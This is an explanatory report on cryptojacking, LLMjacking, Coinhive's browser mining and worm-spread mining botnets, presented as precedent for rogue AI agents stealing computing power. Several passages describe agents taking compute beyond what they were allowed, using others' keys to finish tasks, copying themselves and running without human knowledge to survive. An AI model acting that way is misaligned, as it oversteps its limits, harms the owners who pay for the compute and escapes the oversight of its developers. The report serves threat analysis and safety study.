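# Cryptojacking and cloud account hijacking as precedents for compute theft by rogue AI

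## What stolen computing power is used for: mining and running AI models

Cryptojacking is the use of someone else's computing power to mine cryptocurrency without permission. Mining scripts for web pages date from 2011 (Eskandari, Leoutsarakos and colleagues, 2018, *A first look at browser-based cryptojacking*), and criminals have since hidden miners on office computers, company servers and rented cloud machines. Since 2024 they have also stolen access to AI models, which are expensive to run. AI safety researchers worry that an AI agent (a program in which a language model plans and carries out tasks with little supervision) might steal computing power to keep itself running. Criminals have stolen computing power for years, and their record may offer lessons about agents that might do the same.

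Mining cryptocurrency on stolen computing power earns the thief only money, while running an AI model produces text, code and decisions that the thief can either sell or use.

*SoK* (2021), a survey of cryptojacking malware, defines the practice by the victim's lack of consent and lists electricity use and slower machines as the harms. Security teams usually classify cryptojacking under a broader heading. *Resource Hijacking* (2019), an entry in the public catalogue of attack techniques kept by the American non-profit MITRE, covers mining along with the resale of a victim's bandwidth, text-message fraud and spam. In September 2024 MITRE added a narrower entry, "compute hijacking", for attackers who run heavy jobs on systems they have taken over. It lists mining as one common purpose, so it would also cover an intruder who ran a language model on a hijacked server. LLMjacking, the security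 industry's word for running AI models at the owner's expense through stolen credentials or unprotected servers, falls under two entries, because MITRE classifies the use of cloud-hosted models as "cloud service hijacking".

### How mining works

A cryptocurrency keeps its ledger in blocks of transactions, and proof of work uses a guessing contest to decide who adds the next block. The contest relies on a hash function, which turns any input into a number of fixed length. Changing a single bit of the input gives a completely different output, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from a desired output to an input, as *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, explains. So a miner attaches an arbitrary number called a nonce to the new block and computes the hash. If the hash begins with enough zero bits, the miner publishes the block and collects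 new coins and fees. If not, the miner tries another nonce. Each extra zero required doubles the expected number of guesses, according to Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019), so the network sets the difficulty through the number of zeros it requires. A machine's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second.

A single computer mining Monero, the usual choice of cryptojackers, is unlikely to find a block quickly. Kryptex's *AMD Ryzen 9 9900X* rates that processor, a fast desktop model, at 19,500 hashes a second. In June 2026 the profit calculator WhatToMine listed one group of Monero miners with 404 million hashes a second and 7% of the total, which puts the whole network at about 5.8 billion. Monero adds a block roughly every two minutes, so the desktop working alone would find one about once in thirteen months.

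Mining pools solve this problem by dividing the work among their members and sharing the reward in proportion to effort. A pool measures effort by asking members to report near-solutions, which are hashes that begin with several zeros but not quite enough. Members find near-solutions often, and can't produce them without doing the guessing. Pooling replaces rare, large payouts with small, steady ones, but as Eskandari and colleagues point out, it can't raise anyone's average income. At WhatToMine's June prices, the desktop above would earn about 48 cents a day before fees. An honest owner paying ten cents per kilowatt-hour would spend 29 cents of that on the processor's electricity. A cryptojacker leaves that bill to the victim, but needs a great many machines because each earns so little.

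The pool sends the money to a wallet, which is essentially a pair of cryptographic keys. Anyone can send coins to an address derived from the public key, and whoever holds the private key can spend them. According to the NIST primer, users on an open network can generate any number of addresses without permission. A thief can therefore start earning before giving a name to a bank, an exchange or a customer, and so could software.

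Monero attracts thieves because it obscures who paid whom and how much, and because ordinary processors can still mine it. Eskandari and colleagues cite research that found the concealment weaker than Monero's designers had claimed. Bitcoin mining has long been practical only with ASICs, chips built to compute a single hash function. The same paper quotes an estimate that a desktop processor would take 425 years to find one Bitcoin block. Monero's developers chose puzzles that suit general-purpose processors. The first, CryptoNight, needed about two megabytes of fast memory per instance, which fits in a modern processor's cache. Since 30 November 2019 Monero has used RandomX, which makes the miner execute randomly generated programs while reading from a block of about 2.2 gigabytes of memory. Its developers say that most Intel and AMD processors made since 2011 run it fairly efficiently,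 that graphics cards do worse than their raw power would suggest, that small connected devices lack the memory, and that mining inside a web page is infeasible.

RandomX's defence against specialised hardware has partly weakened. WhatToMine lists a dedicated machine, the Antminer X9, that makes a million guesses a second on 2,500 watts, about two and a half times as many per unit of electricity as the desktop processor. The Monero project is developing a second version of RandomX to improve its resistance. The efficiency gap hardly matters to thieves who don't pay for electricity, because they can still earn something from a hijacked office computer that nobody would buy for mining.

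### How running a model works

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output. A language model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model first processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass, called prefill. It then generates its answer one token at a time, with one pass through the network for each token, in a stage called decode.

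Memory speed usually limits the second stage, when the model generates its output. The chip has to read the model's weights again for every token, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models (2026)* describes arithmetic units that stand idle while they wait. A model with seven billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. A desktop computer whose memory delivers 70 gigabytes a second can read those weights five times a second, so it can generate at most five tokens a second. An H200, one of NVIDIA's data-centre accelerators, reads about 4,800 gigabytes a second, which raises the limit to about 340 tokens a second. This is why people run large models on accelerators, and why thieves need different machines to run them than to mine Monero.

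Besides its weights, a running model keeps in memory the intermediate results for every token of the conversation so far, called the KV cache. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this cache to a private notebook for each conversation, which the model rereads in full at every step. The cache can take more memory than the weights. *PackKV* (2025) gives the example of a seven-billion-parameter model that needs 14 gigabytes for its weights and 50 for the cache of a 100,000-token text. Each conversation needs its own cache, but all the conversations running on a machine can share the weights, since one fetch from memory serves all of them at once. Running dozens of copies of an agent on a hijacked server therefore uses its capacity much better than running a single conversation, which wastes most of it.

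A thief who wants inference can get it in two ways. The first is to hijack a machine and install an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. NVIDIA lists a family of these from the French company Mistral, ranging from models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, small enough for a single graphics card, to one with 675 billion. For the largest, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide from the open-source project vLLM, specifies eight H200 GPUs, or four of the newer B200s for a compressed version that works best on shorter texts. *Kimi K3*, a leading Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses only 104 billion of them for any one token, but which ones it uses changes from token to token, so a server normally keeps them all loaded, which takes 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each.

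Whoever controls a hijacked machine can choose which AI model to run on it, alter the model and remove its refusals. No AI company sees the prompts, and the victim sees only that the machine is under heavy load.

The second way does not require control of a machine. A cloud credential is a key, token or password that lets its holder use a cloud account and run up charges on it. A thief with a stolen credential can send prompts to a hosted model, which runs on the provider's hardware and is billed to the account's owner. This gives the thief access to the strongest closed models, whose weights no outsider has, but the provider can filter the requests, log them and cancel the key. An exposed endpoint, which is an AI model server that its owner has left reachable from the internet without a password or key, falls between the two. The thief uses the owner's hardware and whichever model the owner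 chose to run on it.

### The two workloads compared

The table sets Monero mining beside the running of an open-weight model on a hijacked machine.

| | Mining Monero | Running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Most Intel and AMD processors made since 2011 | One graphics card for small models; four to eight data-centre accelerators for a model of 675 billion parameters |
| Memory | About 2.2 GB, plus 2 MB of processor cache per thread | From a few gigabytes to more than a terabyte for the weights, plus a cache that grows with the text |
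| Network traffic | Small, regular messages to a pool | One large download of the weights, then little more than text; heavy if several machines share one model |
| Interruption | Costs almost nothing, since each guess stands alone | Wipes the cache, so the model must reread the whole text before it goes on |
| Who must pay the thief | The currency's network, through a pool; then someone who buys the coins | Nobody, if the thief uses the output; otherwise a customer |
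| Useful without a sale? | No | Yes |

Interruption hurts inference less than the table may suggest. An agent that saves its transcript elsewhere can lose a machine and resume on another, though it must rebuild the cache with a fresh prefill. Each token in the transcript is a few bytes of text, but it adds about 500 kilobytes to the cache in Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, according to *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026). The same paper reports that reusing the cache from earlier turns cut computation by 54%, a rough guide to how much work an agent would repeat if it kept losing its machines. The weights are a bigger problem, since every new machine needs hundreds of gigabytes of them before it can run a large model.

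The last two rows matter more for the comparison with AI agents. Miners can earn money at any hour and at any scale, because the network pays whoever finds the block, regardless of whose electricity was used. But a hash has no other use, so every cryptojacker depends on pools, exchanges and the price of the coin. Stolen inference has no automatic buyer, so a thief who wants money from it has to find customers. A thief who wants the output can use it without selling anything.

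### Three kinds of thief

Human criminals steal computing power to make money at someone else's expense. They include organised gangs and insiders. *SoK* describes one case in which police arrested scientists for putting miners on their own institution's servers. Mining suits these criminals because it needs no customers. Stolen model access suits them if they can resell it or have their own use for a model, such as writing fraudulent messages. In either case, they stop when the trouble outweighs the income.

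Criminals now also have AI agents that steal for them. In October 2026, the security company Symantec described an agent, built by attackers, that hijacks AI models left open to the internet and uses them to steal passwords and keys and to mine cryptocurrency, as Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. The operation thus combines mining with running AI models, and the stolen inference helps carry out further theft. The attackers designed the agent to run a whole attack without human intervention, according to Poireault (2026) in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, goes further and calls the agent rogue.

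A rogue agent, strictly defined, acts outside the control of its developer and of any authorised user. An agent that works for a criminal is not rogue in this sense, however few instructions it needs. A rogue agent would have no one behind it like the people behind Symantec's agent, who chose its goal, expect to profit and could be arrested.

A rogue agent might take computing power simply because it is persistent at a task. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that developers train agents to solve problems by whatever means they find, and more computing power often helps. Its author, Robert Wiblin, cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found that the account it had been told to use had run out of credits. An agent in that position could use someone else's key, if it had access to one, just to finish the job.

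The other reason is survival, because an agent exists only while some machine runs its model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a set of tests called RepliBench to measure the abilities an agent would need to copy itself in the wild, including obtaining its own weights, installing itself on new machines, and acquiring money or computing power. Obtaining the weights is a serious hurdle for an agent built on a closed model. It could use a stolen key to keep calling the same model, but the model would still run on servers belonging to its developer or a cloud provider, and either company could cut it off. An agent built on an open-weight model can simply download its weights. Mining would be less direct for both kinds of agent, because they would have to spend the coins on renting computing power when they could have used the stolen computing power itself.

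METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It examined the risk of a "rogue deployment", which it defines as agents "running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". METR judged that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It expected their plausible robustness to grow substantially within months. The assessment covered agents on their developers' own computers. An agent running elsewhere on the internet would have to find computing power on strangers' servers and accounts, as cryptojackers have since 2011.

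## Mining in website visitors' browsers: the rise and end of Coinhive, 2017 to 2019

A web page can use a visitor's processor without breaking into the computer, because browsers run the code that pages send them. The first scripts to do this mined Bitcoin, until specialised chips made them pointless. In *Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining*, Rüth, Zimmermann and colleagues (2018) found only 31 copies of jsMiner, a once-popular Bitcoin mining script, across some 138 million domains. Eskandari and colleagues recount that the developers of Tidbit, another Bitcoin miner for web pages, agreed to shut it down in a 2015 settlement with New Jersey's attorney general.

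Monero, a cryptocurrency that can be mined effectively on ordinary processors, revived the idea of mining in browsers. Coinhive, a German company, launched its miner on 14 September 2017 and first tried it out on an image board as a way for users to pay. Three days after the launch, The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, was caught running the miner in visitors' browsers without telling them. The first Coinhive clones appeared the following week.

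### From a page view to a payout

A site owner who signed up with Coinhive received an identifier called a site key and pasted a few lines of code into the site's pages. Each visitor's browser then downloaded Coinhive's script, which counted the processor's cores and normally started one background thread per core. The threads computed Monero's hash function in WebAssembly, a low-level code format that browsers had just adopted and that runs much faster than ordinary web scripts.

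*Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (Musch, Wressnegger and colleagues, 2018) documents the messages between the browser and Coinhive's pool. The script logged in with the site key and received data to hash and a target. In the paper's example, one hash in 256 met the target, so the pool credited the site key with 256 hashes for each qualifying hash the browser sent back. Mining stopped when the visitor closed the tab.

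Coinhive kept 30% of the Monero and paid 70% to the holder of the site key. The pages contained the key but not a wallet address, so outsiders usually couldn't tell who was being paid, or whether two keys belonged to the same person. The key holder also decided how much of the visitor's processing power the script used. By default it used all that was available, while Coinhive's own example used 70%. Musch and colleagues found that most sites used between 50% and 70%, though about one in twenty tried to start more threads than the processor could run.

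Coinhive scrambled the data it sent to its miner, which unscrambled it deep inside the WebAssembly code, apparently to stop people from using the miner with other pools. This didn't work for long. Almost all the WebAssembly miners that Musch and colleagues collected, including those from Coinhive's competitors, were close variants of Coinhive's original.

### Who put the miners there

Coinhive promoted mining as a replacement for advertisements, and some site owners did offer visitors a choice. In October 2017 the company added AuthedMine, a version that waited for the visitor's permission. Bijmans, Booij and Doerr (2019), in *Inadvertently Making Cyber Criminals Rich*, crawled 1.8 million websites around the start of 2019 and found AuthedMine on 227 of them and JSEcoin, a competitor that also asked first, on 2,477. Another 10,100 sites mined without asking. Coinhive's link-shortening service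 mined visibly, showing a progress bar while the browser computed a set number of hashes before forwarding the visitor to the page. Rüth and colleagues counted 1.7 million of these links, but ten users had created about 85% of them.

Either a site's owner or an intruder could set up mining without permission, and a crawler finds the same script in both cases. Bijmans and colleagues tried to tell the two apart by site key. They found that 78% of the keys each appeared on only one site, which suggests owners acting alone, although an intruder could have used a new key for every site. But 57% of the mining sites belonged to 204 campaigns whose sites shared a key, a server or a script. The largest campaign covered 987 sites that had installed WordPress plugins and themes containing a hidden miner. These proportions are rough, because the researchers had added sites to their crawl by searching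 for mining code.

Intruders preferred shared software because one break-in reached many sites. In February 2018, someone planted a miner on about 4,200 websites by tampering with Browsealoud, a plugin that reads web pages aloud. The affected sites included that of the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. Others bought advertisements to deliver miners. For nearly a week in January 2018, YouTube showed users in several countries ads that contained Coinhive's script.

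Hijacking routers gave attackers an even wider reach. From July 2018 they exploited a flaw in routers made by the Latvian company MikroTik to insert a miner into the unencrypted web pages that passed through. The miner ran in the visitor's browser, but the website itself was clean, so crawling websites could not detect it. *Inadvertently Making Cybercriminals Rich* (Bijmans, 2019), the master's thesis from the same project, tracked the campaign through internet scans and traffic records. Over ten months the attackers infected 1.4 million routers, about 70% of all MikroTik devices in use, with a peak of 460,618 infected at once on 19 December 2018. Owners or providers patched half of the infected routers within 18 days, so the attackers kept adding new ones. They may also have taken routers from each other, since 55% of the devices carried more than one site key over the period.

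The router attackers began with Coinhive and a clone called Cryptoloot. From September, many moved to CoinImp, which advertised no fee, or to Omine, which charged 2%. In late January 2019, the number of infected routers fell from 440,254 to 67,934 within three days. Bijmans found no evidence of a coordinated clean-up that would explain the drop.

### How many sites mined

Musch and colleagues reported that about 1 in 500 of the most popular websites mined, while Rüth and colleagues put the share below 1 in 1,250. Both teams measured in the first half of 2018, and their figures differ mostly because they counted different things.

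Musch and colleagues looked for mining behaviour by opening the front page of every site on the Alexa list of the million most popular websites and measuring for five seconds how hard each page worked the processor. This gave them 4,627 suspicious sites. They left each of these open for 30 seconds without touching it, and counted the site as an active miner if a single function still used 10% or more of the processor. They found 1,939 active miners, or 0.19% of the list. They then searched the remaining sites for copies of the same code, which brought the total to 2,506, including sites whose miners were broken or waiting for a click.

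Rüth and colleagues first downloaded the start of each front page for 137 million .com, .net and .org domains and the Alexa list, without running any code, and compared the text with NoCoin, a public blocklist of mining scripts. They then opened the Alexa and .org sites in a real Chrome browser and checked whether the WebAssembly code that ran matched any of about 160 samples they had collected and classified by hand.

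| Study | Sites examined | What counted as mining | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musch and colleagues | Alexa top million, 2018 | One function kept the processor busy for 30 seconds | 0.19% |
| Rüth and colleagues, first pass | 137 million domains and the Alexa list, 2018 | Page text matched a blocklist | Under 0.08% |
| Rüth and colleagues, second pass | Alexa top million, May 2018 | Known mining code ran in the browser | 737 sites, under 0.08% |
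| Bijmans and colleagues | Alexa top million, winter 2018–19 | Known mining code, with signs that it was active | 0.065% |
| Bijmans and colleagues | 48.9 million random domains, early 2019 | The same | 0.011% |

Part of the gap comes from which sites were examined. Miners were more common on popular sites, and Bijmans and colleagues found them six times as often on the Alexa list as in a random sample of domains. But that can't explain why Rüth and colleagues found only 737 mining sites on the Alexa list itself, against 1,939. The main reason is probably the detection method. Their browser waited at most 15 seconds for a page to load and recognised only code they had already classified, whereas a processor profile also catches previously unseen miners. It can also catch badly written but innocent pages, though when Musch and colleagues checked for this, less than 4% of the WebAssembly they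 had collected looked unlike the rest. The Alexa list is also unstable, and Holz, Perino and colleagues (2020) note in *A Retrospective Analysis of User Exposure to (Illicit) Cryptocurrency Mining* that up to half of its entries could change in a day.

The often-quoted finding that Coinhive served 75% of mining sites should be treated with similar caution, because it comes from the blocklist pass and the blocklist covered Coinhive much better than its competitors. In the browser pass on the Alexa list, 311 of the 737 miners (about 42%) used Coinhive's code. Bijmans and colleagues found it on 49% of the mining sites in their random sample.

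These crawls don't show how many people the miners reached. Holz and colleagues analyzed 280 billion past connections from North American university and research networks, and past traffic from a European mobile operator with tens of millions of subscribers. They concluded that users had rarely encountered miners, and then only briefly. They also found that makers or suppliers of cheap phones had preinstalled apps that mined cryptocurrency, which no crawl would have revealed.

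### What a visitor was worth

The best figure for Coinhive's total income comes from the Monero ledger. A pool has to tell its miners which block to work on, so Rüth and colleagues posed as a miner and asked Coinhive's servers for a new job every half second. Each job contained a fingerprint of the transactions in the proposed block. If the fingerprint matched a block later added to the ledger, Coinhive must have mined that block. Over four weeks, Coinhive mined about 8.5 of the 720 blocks added each day, or 1.18%. This brought in a total of 1,271 Monero, worth roughly $150,000, of which Coinhive kept about $45,000. The researchers estimated that this required between 58,000 and 292,000 browsers mining at any given moment.

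Mining earned a site's owner very little per visitor. In May 2018 Coinhive paid 0.00005749 Monero per million hashes, when one Monero cost $225. Musch and colleagues assumed that an average computer makes 80 hashes a second, and found that visitors stayed on mining sites for roughly three minutes. A visit therefore produced about 14,400 hashes and earned the site's owner about 0.019 cents. A thousand visits earned about 19 cents, while a thousand views of an advertisement typically earned a dollar. The average mining site made $5.80 a day, and the most lucrative, a film site called cinecalidad.to, made about $340.

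Eskandari and colleagues obtained the financial records of one Coinhive customer, which ran the miner on 11,000 parked domains (registered addresses with no proper site behind them). Over three months, it mined during 105,580 visits averaging 24 seconds each, earning $7.69 in total. That is about 1.1 cents per hour of mining, compared with 0.37 cents in the estimate above. The two figures agree reasonably well, given that Monero's price was higher and Coinhive paid more Monero per hash in the period the records cover.

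None of these studies measured power draw at the socket, so the visitor's cost has to be estimated from assumptions. If the miner added 40 watts to the computer's consumption and the visitor paid ten cents per kilowatt-hour, three minutes of mining cost the visitor 0.02 cents, almost exactly what the site received. The loss ratio (the victim's cost divided by the thief's income) was then about one. It would have been higher in countries with expensive electricity, and it rose as Monero's price fell. At $92, the average price in the last five months of 2018, the same payout in coins would have given a ratio of about 2.6. The charge was too small for any visitor to notice on a bill, but people did notice a noisy fan and a slow computer.

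Bijmans probably overestimated the earnings from hijacked routers. Bijmans calculated that the ten most profitable site keys on those routers earned more than $1 million a month in total, and called this conservative because it allowed only six seconds per visit. Four of the keys were Coinhive's, and their share would have required about 5,800 Monero a month, more than four times what all of Coinhive mined in July 2018. The routers were added after that, so Coinhive could have grown, but Bijmans and colleagues saw traffic to all the mining services decline after the summer. More likely, the calculation counted too many visits because it treated every unencrypted web connection as one. Browsers often open several connections for one page, and much other software uses the same kind of connection without running a script, so the count of mined blocks is a safer guide.

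### Why Coinhive closed

On 26 February 2019 Coinhive announced that mining would stop on 8 March and that customers had until the end of April to withdraw their balances. The company said its service was no longer "economically viable" and gave three reasons, which The Hacker News (2019) quoted: its hash rate had dropped by more than half after Monero's last rule change, the price of Monero had fallen by over 85% in a year, and Monero was about to change its mining algorithm again on 9 March.

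The arithmetic supports this account. If Coinhive's share of the blocks fell in line with its hash rate, then half the blocks at 15% of the price left it with about 7.5% of its earlier income in dollars. To keep mining after the next change of algorithm, it would have had to rewrite its miner for a business that earned very little. The fall in Monero's price alone had caused much of the lost income by the middle of 2018. Rüth and colleagues valued the Monero that Coinhive mined in four weeks at $120 per coin, but at the January peak of $400 it would have been worth about $500,000.

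The statement did not blame blocklists or browsers, although ad-blockers had started blocking Coinhive within a week of its launch and Opera later built NoCoin into its browser. Eskandari and colleagues observed that Coinhive's early growth slowed around when the blocking began.

The lists missed many mining sites, however. When Rüth and colleagues loaded sites in a browser, NoCoin missed 82% of the mining sites on the Alexa list and 67% of those under .org. It also raised many false alarms, as only 129 of the 993 Alexa sites it flagged ran mining code. Musch and colleagues tested three lists against their 2,506 sites. The best, from the browser extension MinerBlock, recognised 56%, and the other two about 42% each. A site owner could get past a list by renaming the script or hosting a copy. In the same study, 940 sites contacted Coinhive's pool without loading the script from Coinhive's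 address.

The fall in Monero's price made Coinhive's remaining business not worth running. Blocking doesn't explain the timing, because Coinhive's hash rate held steady at 5.5 to 5.8 million hashes a second from May to July 2018, long after ad-blockers had started blocking it. The ad-blockers may well have kept Coinhive smaller, though, and pushed some of its customers towards lesser-known services.

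### What remained afterwards

Varlioglu, Ozer and colleagues (2020), in *Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?*, rechecked 2,770 sites that an earlier study had listed as mining in February 2018. Some months after the shutdown, only 24 still mined. They presented this as a 99% decline after Coinhive closed, but most of the sites had stopped earlier, and the shutdown ended most of the mining that remained. When Bijmans and colleagues crawled the same list on 12 February 2019, two weeks before the shutdown was announced, only 14% of the sites they could reach were mining. Owners had given up mining, sites had closed, and administrators had removed planted scripts.

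Few sites switched to a competitor. Bijmans and colleagues revisited the mining sites they had found until May 2019. They saw only a small increase in the use of Cryptoloot and CoinImp, which came when Coinhive's servers went offline and pages began to show errors. They took this as further evidence that many owners had never installed the miner themselves. In September 2019, more than 7,000 websites still contained Coinhive's defunct script, according to Varlioglu and colleagues.

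Attentive operators kept mining after Coinhive closed. Varlioglu and colleagues traced the eight scripts still running on the 24 surviving sites and found 632 websites that used them. One was cinecalidad.to, the top earner of 2018, which had switched to a different mining service.

The most recent check is much narrower than the crawls of 2018 and 2019. Tanana (2025), in *Performance analysis of common browser extensions for cryptojacking detection*, took 3,986 addresses from two databases of mining sites and found 553 still online, of which 373 appeared to be mining. These figures don't measure how common the practice is, because the addresses came from lists of known mining sites. Tanana doesn't report which currencies the sites mined, which would be interesting to know because Monero's present algorithm is supposed to rule out mining in browsers. The test showed that protection from browser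 extensions had not improved. MinerBlock, again the best, stopped 101 of the 373 sites, and AdGuard, an ad-blocker with 13 million users, stopped none.

### Many weak machines and one intermediary

Coinhive assembled a network of at least tens of thousands of processors, hardly any of which stayed for more than a few minutes. It could do so because it wrote the miner, ran the pool, kept the accounts and paid out the coins, which the site owners couldn't do themselves. Dependence on one company also made the network fragile. About three quarters of the mining sites in the first crawl by Bijmans and colleagues relied on Coinhive, and its decision to shut down ended the mining there within days. Losing the intermediary mattered less to operators who monitored their mining and could switch to another service, as the router attackers did to save on fees.

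The studies of browser mining don't address whether a thief could use browsers in this way to run AI models, but a rough calculation is possible. A small model with three billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, has 1.5 gigabytes of weights. A visitor with a connection of 100 megabits a second would need two minutes to download them, which leaves one minute of an average visit. In that minute, a computer that reads 70 gigabytes a second from memory could produce at most 2,800 tokens, and in practice a browser would produce fewer.

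The model's weights would also have to be sent to visitors' browsers. For a site with about 25,000 visits a day, the average that Musch and colleagues found, this would mean sending 37 terabytes daily. Even at an assumed and very low price of a tenth of a cent per gigabyte, that would cost $37 a day, while mining earned such a site $5.80 a day. A thief could avoid this cost by pointing browsers to a free public copy of the model, as long as its host tolerated the traffic.

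Larger models would have to be split among many visitors, so every token would pass through a chain of home internet connections. If one visitor closed the tab, the chain would break and part of the conversation's cache would be lost. The work would also be harder to check. A pool can verify a hash by computing it once, but no test that takes comparably little computation can show whether a stranger's browser has run a model correctly.

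Streaming sites offer the best conditions for running jobs in visitors' browsers, since visitors to one site in the study by Musch and colleagues stayed for 13 minutes on average. In that time a browser could use a small model to translate some paragraphs or sort a batch of messages, provided that each job was short and losing a few was acceptable. An agent that needs a large model and must keep track of a long task could not rely on browser tabs.

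## Mining botnets spread by worms through servers and office computers

A miner installed on a computer can run day and night and restart after a reboot, unlike one in a web page, but the thief has to break in first. From 2017, several groups automated the break-ins and built botnets (networks of compromised machines controlled by one operator) of tens or hundreds of thousands of machines. Many of these botnets spread through worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next without human help.

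### How a mining botnet grows

The cycle begins with software that scans internet addresses for machines running a service with a known flaw or a weak password. When it finds one, it breaks in and installs a small program that contacts the operator's command server, downloads a miner and retrieves the addresses of the mining pool and wallet to use.

Two miners on the same processor have to share it, so the second to arrive gains by deleting the first. Sophos (2019) described how the botnet Smominru, which it calls MyKings, removed competing malware and then closed the security hole it had used to get in. The botnet also installed several independent ways of restarting itself. If a clean-up missed even a few of its components, they could download the rest again.

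Finally, the captured machine starts scanning the internet and its own office network. Each new machine adds scanning capacity, so a worm spreads faster as it grows, until it runs short of vulnerable machines.

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019) found in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* that some criminals paid the owners of existing botnets to install miners instead of spreading the miners themselves. On underground forums, a Monero miner disguised to evade antivirus software cost $35 on average.

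### The EternalBlue botnets

EternalBlue is a US National Security Agency attack tool that exploits a flaw in the Windows file-sharing service. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017, after Microsoft had issued a patch. On 12 May the ransomware WannaCry used it to spread around the world.

A mining botnet called Adylkuzz had been using the same tool since at least 2 May, and possibly since 24 April. Researchers at the security company Proofpoint found it while studying WannaCry. They connected a vulnerable machine to the internet, expecting it to catch the ransomware, but it was infected with a miner instead. Proofpoint's *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Mining Malware Spreading for Weeks Via EternalBlue/DoublePulsar* reports that they repeated the test several times and the machine joined the botnet within 20 minutes each time. The Canadian government issued its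 warning, CCIRC's *Alert* (2017), on 18 May, more than two weeks after the mining had begun.

According to SonicWall's *Attackers use EternalBlue exploit to enroll Adylkuzz mining botnet*, the attackers scanned for victims with separate tools, and Adylkuzz could not spread by itself, so it wasn't strictly a worm. Proofpoint identified more than 20 computers set up to do the scanning, including rented virtual servers. After each break-in, Adylkuzz blocked the file-sharing service to keep other malware out. Proofpoint thought this might have limited the spread of WannaCry, so some victims whose processors were used for mining may have avoided losing their files.

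The size of Adylkuzz is uncertain. SC Magazine's *Cryptocurrency miner Adylkuzz attack could be bigger than WannaCry* quotes an early Proofpoint estimate of hundreds of thousands of machines. *Meet Adylkuzz*, by the antivirus company Avast, reports that Avast had blocked about 92,000 attempts by the miner and 250,000 by the WannaCry ransomware, but these are attempts on its own customers, not infections. Proofpoint found three wallet addresses that had received a total of about $43,000 in roughly three weeks, and expected there to be many more. It did not say where the victims were. Two internet companies, Cloudflare and Choopa, acted as soon as Proofpoint alerted them, but it is unclear how long Adylkuzz went on mining.

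Smominru was larger and lasted much longer. Proofpoint's *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators*, from early 2018, puts it at more than 526,000 Windows machines, most of them probably servers, with the highest numbers in Russia, India and Taiwan. The botnet had mined about 8,900 XMR, then worth between $2.8 million and $3.6 million, and was adding roughly 24 XMR a day, worth about $8,500. Its daily income in coins had already fallen, as one of its earlier wallets took in about 6,800 XMR between September 2017 and 13 January 2018, or at least 50 a day.

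WannaMine, the third of these botnets, relied less on EternalBlue. According to *WannaMine Cryptomining* (2018), by the security company CrowdStrike, it first collected passwords from an infected machine and tried them on neighbouring machines, using the exploit only where the passwords failed. A patch alone therefore did not protect an office where one machine was infected and the others accepted the same passwords. CrowdStrike gave no figures for WannaMine's size, income or geography, but reported that the miner had overloaded one client's processors so badly that nearly all of the client's systems were unusable. WannaMine survived the clean-ups, and CrowdStrike's *Weeding out WannaMine v4.0* later gave instructions for removing the botnet's fourth version.

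### What the counts measured

Proofpoint used a sinkhole to count the machines in the Smominru botnet. Infected machines regularly contact certain internet domains for instructions, and researchers who take control of one of those domains can record every machine that connects to it.

Such a record can overcount or undercount computers. A computer whose internet provider keeps changing its address may appear many times, while fifty office computers behind one shared address may appear once. The record also includes machines that still call in after their miner has crashed, and a running total includes machines that their owners have since cleaned. Sophos counted about 43,900 public addresses for Smominru in 2019 and left out another 10,973 internal addresses because it was less sure that they belonged to different computers.

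Figures for new infections can be just as hard to interpret. The security company Guardicore gained access to one of Smominru's servers and reported 90,000 infections in August 2019, at a rate of 4,700 a day, according to SecurityWeek's *Smominru Botnet Infects Thousands of Hosts Daily*. That rate would produce about 146,000 infections over the full month. The two figures are consistent only if many infections were repeats or the rate held for only part of the month.

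Mining income is a better check on a botnet's size, because a pool pays only for work its machines have done. In January 2018, Biasini, Brumaghin and colleagues at Cisco's security group Talos assumed that an average computer made 125 hashes a second and calculated that 350,000 hashes a second would yield 2.24 XMR a day. At that rate, Smominru's 24 XMR a day required 3.75 million hashes a second, the output of about 30,000 average computers at full load. Even its earlier 50 XMR a day would have needed only about 63,000 computers.

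If all 526,000 machines had been mining at once, each would have averaged only about seven hashes a second, so most of them were probably mining part of the time or not at all. Old servers with few cores are slower than an average desktop, and the operators may have had wallets that Proofpoint missed, but these hardly explain an eighteenfold difference. The sinkhole's count is still a useful measure of how many machines the worm could reach.

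### What one machine earned

Smominru earned $8,500 a day from 526,000 machines, or about 1.6 cents a day per machine, which is about six dollars a year. If 30,000 of the machines did all the mining, each earned about 28 cents a day. An ordinary server in the botnet earned something between these two daily amounts, and the table shows that later figures were even lower.

| Botnet | Machines | Mining income | Per machine per day |
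|---|---|---|---|
| Smominru, early 2018 (Proofpoint) | 526,000 in a sinkhole count | $8,500 a day | 1.6 cents |
| Smominru, December 2019 (Sophos) | 43,900 public addresses | $300 a day | 0.7 cents |
| Retadup, 2019 (Avast) | 850,000, counted over seven weeks | $4,200 in almost a month, from one known wallet address | 0.02 cents |
| An average computer at full load, January 2018 (Biasini and colleagues) | 1 | | 25 cents |

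The estimate of average income per machine for Retadup, a worm found mostly in Latin America, is far too low. It divides the income of a single wallet address by all the machines counted during the disinfection, and Avast's *Putting an end to Retadup* notes that the operators may have used other mining pools. Weak hardware may also explain part of the low figure, since the infected machines had 2.94 processor cores on average.

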